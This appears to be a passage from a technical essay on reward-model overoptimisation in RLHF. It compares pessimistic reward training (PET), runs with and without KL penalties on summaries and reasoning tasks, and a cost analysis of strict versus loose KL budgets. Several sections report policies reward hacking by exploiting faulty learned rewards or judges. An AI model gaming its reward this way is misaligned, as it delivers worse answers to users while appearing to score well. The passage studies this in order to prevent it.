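At each step, PET samples 64 responses to a prompt, picks the one that the current reward model scores highest, and samples a reference response. It then trains the reward model to shrink the gap between the two scores while still predicting the preference labels. Most adversarial methods train an opposing policy, which can make training unstable. PET doesn't need one because picking the highest-scoring response is already the best move against the current reward model. After this training, developers run PPO on the reward model with no KL term.

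PET still has a setting for the amount of distrust, $1/w$. Xu and colleagues use $w=10$, a value taken from earlier work on DPO. In their theory, $w$ grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the pessimism fades as data accumulate.

PET does well on the padded-answer example. Suppose annotators who like headings compare pairs of reference answers, and their choices match the proxy's scores. With $n=64$ and $w=10$, the objective is lowest when the thorough and padded answers both score about 0.31 above the brief one. The padded answer loses its lead even though the annotators preferred it, because it appears in only 2% of the comparisons but would be selected in 47% of best-of-64 draws. If training then raises the probability of both answers by the same factor, 97% of responses are thorough and the true reward is 1.94. But PET would change the scores in the same way if the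 padded answer's true reward were 4, as the proxy scores it, and the policy's true reward would then be only 2.06.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with a billion parameters. A larger language model compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The starting policy's summaries won 25.6% of the time.

| Reward model used by PPO | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
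|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% at 11.6 nats | 40.8% at 114 nats |
| Ordinary proxy | 40.2% at 9.2 nats | 7.2% at 193 nats |

They conclude that KL penalties exclude good policies, and the policy at 114 nats is an example. A limit near the 6 or 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used would have excluded it. However, ordinary PPO with a KL penalty did nearly as well at 9.2 nats, so excluding the distant policy would have lost 0.6 percentage points. Averaged over two seeds, the gap was 0.9 points. PET's policy had a clearer advantage in direct comparisons, beating ordinary PPO's 57.2% of the time, but it beat DPO's only 51.2% of the time. They list only one KL coefficient, 0.05, so a better-tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap.

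They also trained policies to continue IMDB film reviews with positive sentiment. The model that labelled the training preferences also scored the results, so the true reward was known. PET reached 98.3% with one seed, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty. PET's average over two seeds was 96.1%, which implies about 93.9% for the second seed, below DPO.

The theory behind PET gives less support for dropping the KL penalty than these experiments do. Its guarantee covers only policies produced by best-of-n sampling, which at $n=64$ stay within about 3.2 nats of the starting policy. Xu and colleagues show that adding a KL penalty would loosen their upper bound on how far a policy falls short, but a looser bound doesn't mean the policy is worse.

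### Why reasoning runs dropped the KL term

Wang and colleagues point to large training runs that succeeded without a KL penalty. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without the penalty. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. They argued that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. The model scored 50% on a 2024 competition exam, compared with 30% for basic GRPO, but the paper credits other changes for that gain and does not test the effect of removing the KL penalty separately.

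*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without a KL term, using PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Runs without the term had the best average benchmark score, while those with it learned more slowly. Dropping the term also saved computation and left one fewer hyperparameter to tune.

The theory predicts these results when the reward is right. If the proxy and the true reward are identical, a KL penalty can only lower the best attainable reward.

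Both projects worked to make their rewards that reliable. Hu and colleagues left out proofs and multiple-choice questions, which their checker could not grade well. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number. Both teams acted on their distrust by choosing which problems to train on. Developers can't do the same for most requests for advice or a summary, because no program can check the answer.

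Even with checkable answers, a KL penalty can help keep training stable. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-parameter model in several stages. They kept the penalty in the first stage to stop the model from drifting too far, and removed it in the second because it would have restricted exploration. *ARMOR* (2026) resumed reasoning runs at the point where performance had begun to decline, but the usual KL penalty could not make training both stable and productive, and accuracy stagnated.

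Learned rewards give a more mixed picture. Removing the KL penalty was disastrous for Xu and colleagues' ordinary proxy. In Çağatan and Akgün's runs without a reference penalty, each update moved the policy further than the last, even in runs that looked healthy early on. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that adding a KL term was an effective remedy when RLHF training collapsed early. In one of its comparisons, however, a run with no KL term scored about as well as one with a coefficient of 0.001, when each was judged at its best checkpoint before any collapse. (The two runs also averaged the loss differently.)

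A KL penalty can also do nothing to prevent overoptimisation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a learned 14-billion-parameter judge, using KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy showed similar reward hacking at every setting when a stronger judge evaluated it. Raising the coefficient within this range brought no measurable benefit, which is a reason to guard against the learned judge's errors in another way.

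### Weighing the two losses

The case for caution is that overoptimisation can cost much more than a missed improvement. Let $q$ be the probability that the reward model has a fault that a loose budget would exploit. Let $G$ be the true reward that a strict budget gives up if there is no such fault, and $L$ the true reward that a loose budget loses, relative to the strict one, if there is. The expected loss is $(1-q)G$ for the strict budget and $qL$ for the loose one, so the strict budget is better when

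$$q>\frac{G}{G+L}$$

| Case | G | L | Strict budget is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on summaries, with or without a KL penalty | 0.6 | 33.0 | 1.8% |
| Worst-case value or GRPO in the regret benchmark | 0.48 | 0.79 | 38% |
| β = 1.33 or β = 0.25 in the padded-answer example | 2.33 | 1.36 | 63% |

For summaries, $L$ is the drop from 40.2% to 7.2% when Xu and colleagues removed the KL penalty. $G$ is harder to measure because their proxy was faulty, so the table uses the 0.6-point lead of PET's unrestrained policy instead. If a sound reward model would have allowed a gain of 10 points, the threshold would be 23%. The benchmark row assumes that an overoptimised GRPO run would return to its starting score. In the padded-answer example, the developer has more to gain than to lose, so the loose budget is better unless the padded answer is more likely than not to be bad.

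Testing policies before release makes looser budgets more attractive. If outside evaluations catch 90% of overoptimised policies and the developer releases the strict policy instead, the expected loss from a fault falls to a tenth, and the threshold for summaries rises from 1.8% to about 15%. In EvalStop's simulations, false alarms wasted only 1.5% of good runs, but the developer has to pay for both training runs and the evaluations.

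The same reasoning applies when the budget can take any value. Suppose the developer is unsure of the best KL limit, and each nat short of it costs $a$ while each nat beyond it costs $b$. Adding a nat to the limit $K$ gains $a$ if the best limit is higher and loses $b$ if it is lower. The two balance when

$$\Pr(\text{best limit}<K)=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose the best KL limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 24 nats. If overshooting it does as much harm as stopping short by the same amount, the developer should choose 14 nats. If overshooting does three times as much harm, the developer should choose 9. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for RL, overshooting the best KL by a factor of two does only slightly more harm than stopping short by the same factor, which justifies only mild caution.

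The hardest part is deciding what to count as a loss. An average gold score can be the same whether a policy gives slightly dull answers on many prompts or dangerous answers on a few, but most people would not consider these equally bad. A missed gain can often be recovered in the next training run, whereas harm to users may be permanent. Wolf and colleagues also found that better labels did not rescue a policy that had already overoptimised. These are good reasons to set $L$ well above the measured drop in score when a policy will go straight to users, and closer to it when a failed run would waste only computing time.

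Strict budgets can also harm users if the starting policy is bad. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation policy learned to copy sentences, but its summaries were accurate far more often than the starting policy's. A developer who refused to train on a flawed reward model would have left users with the less accurate summaries.
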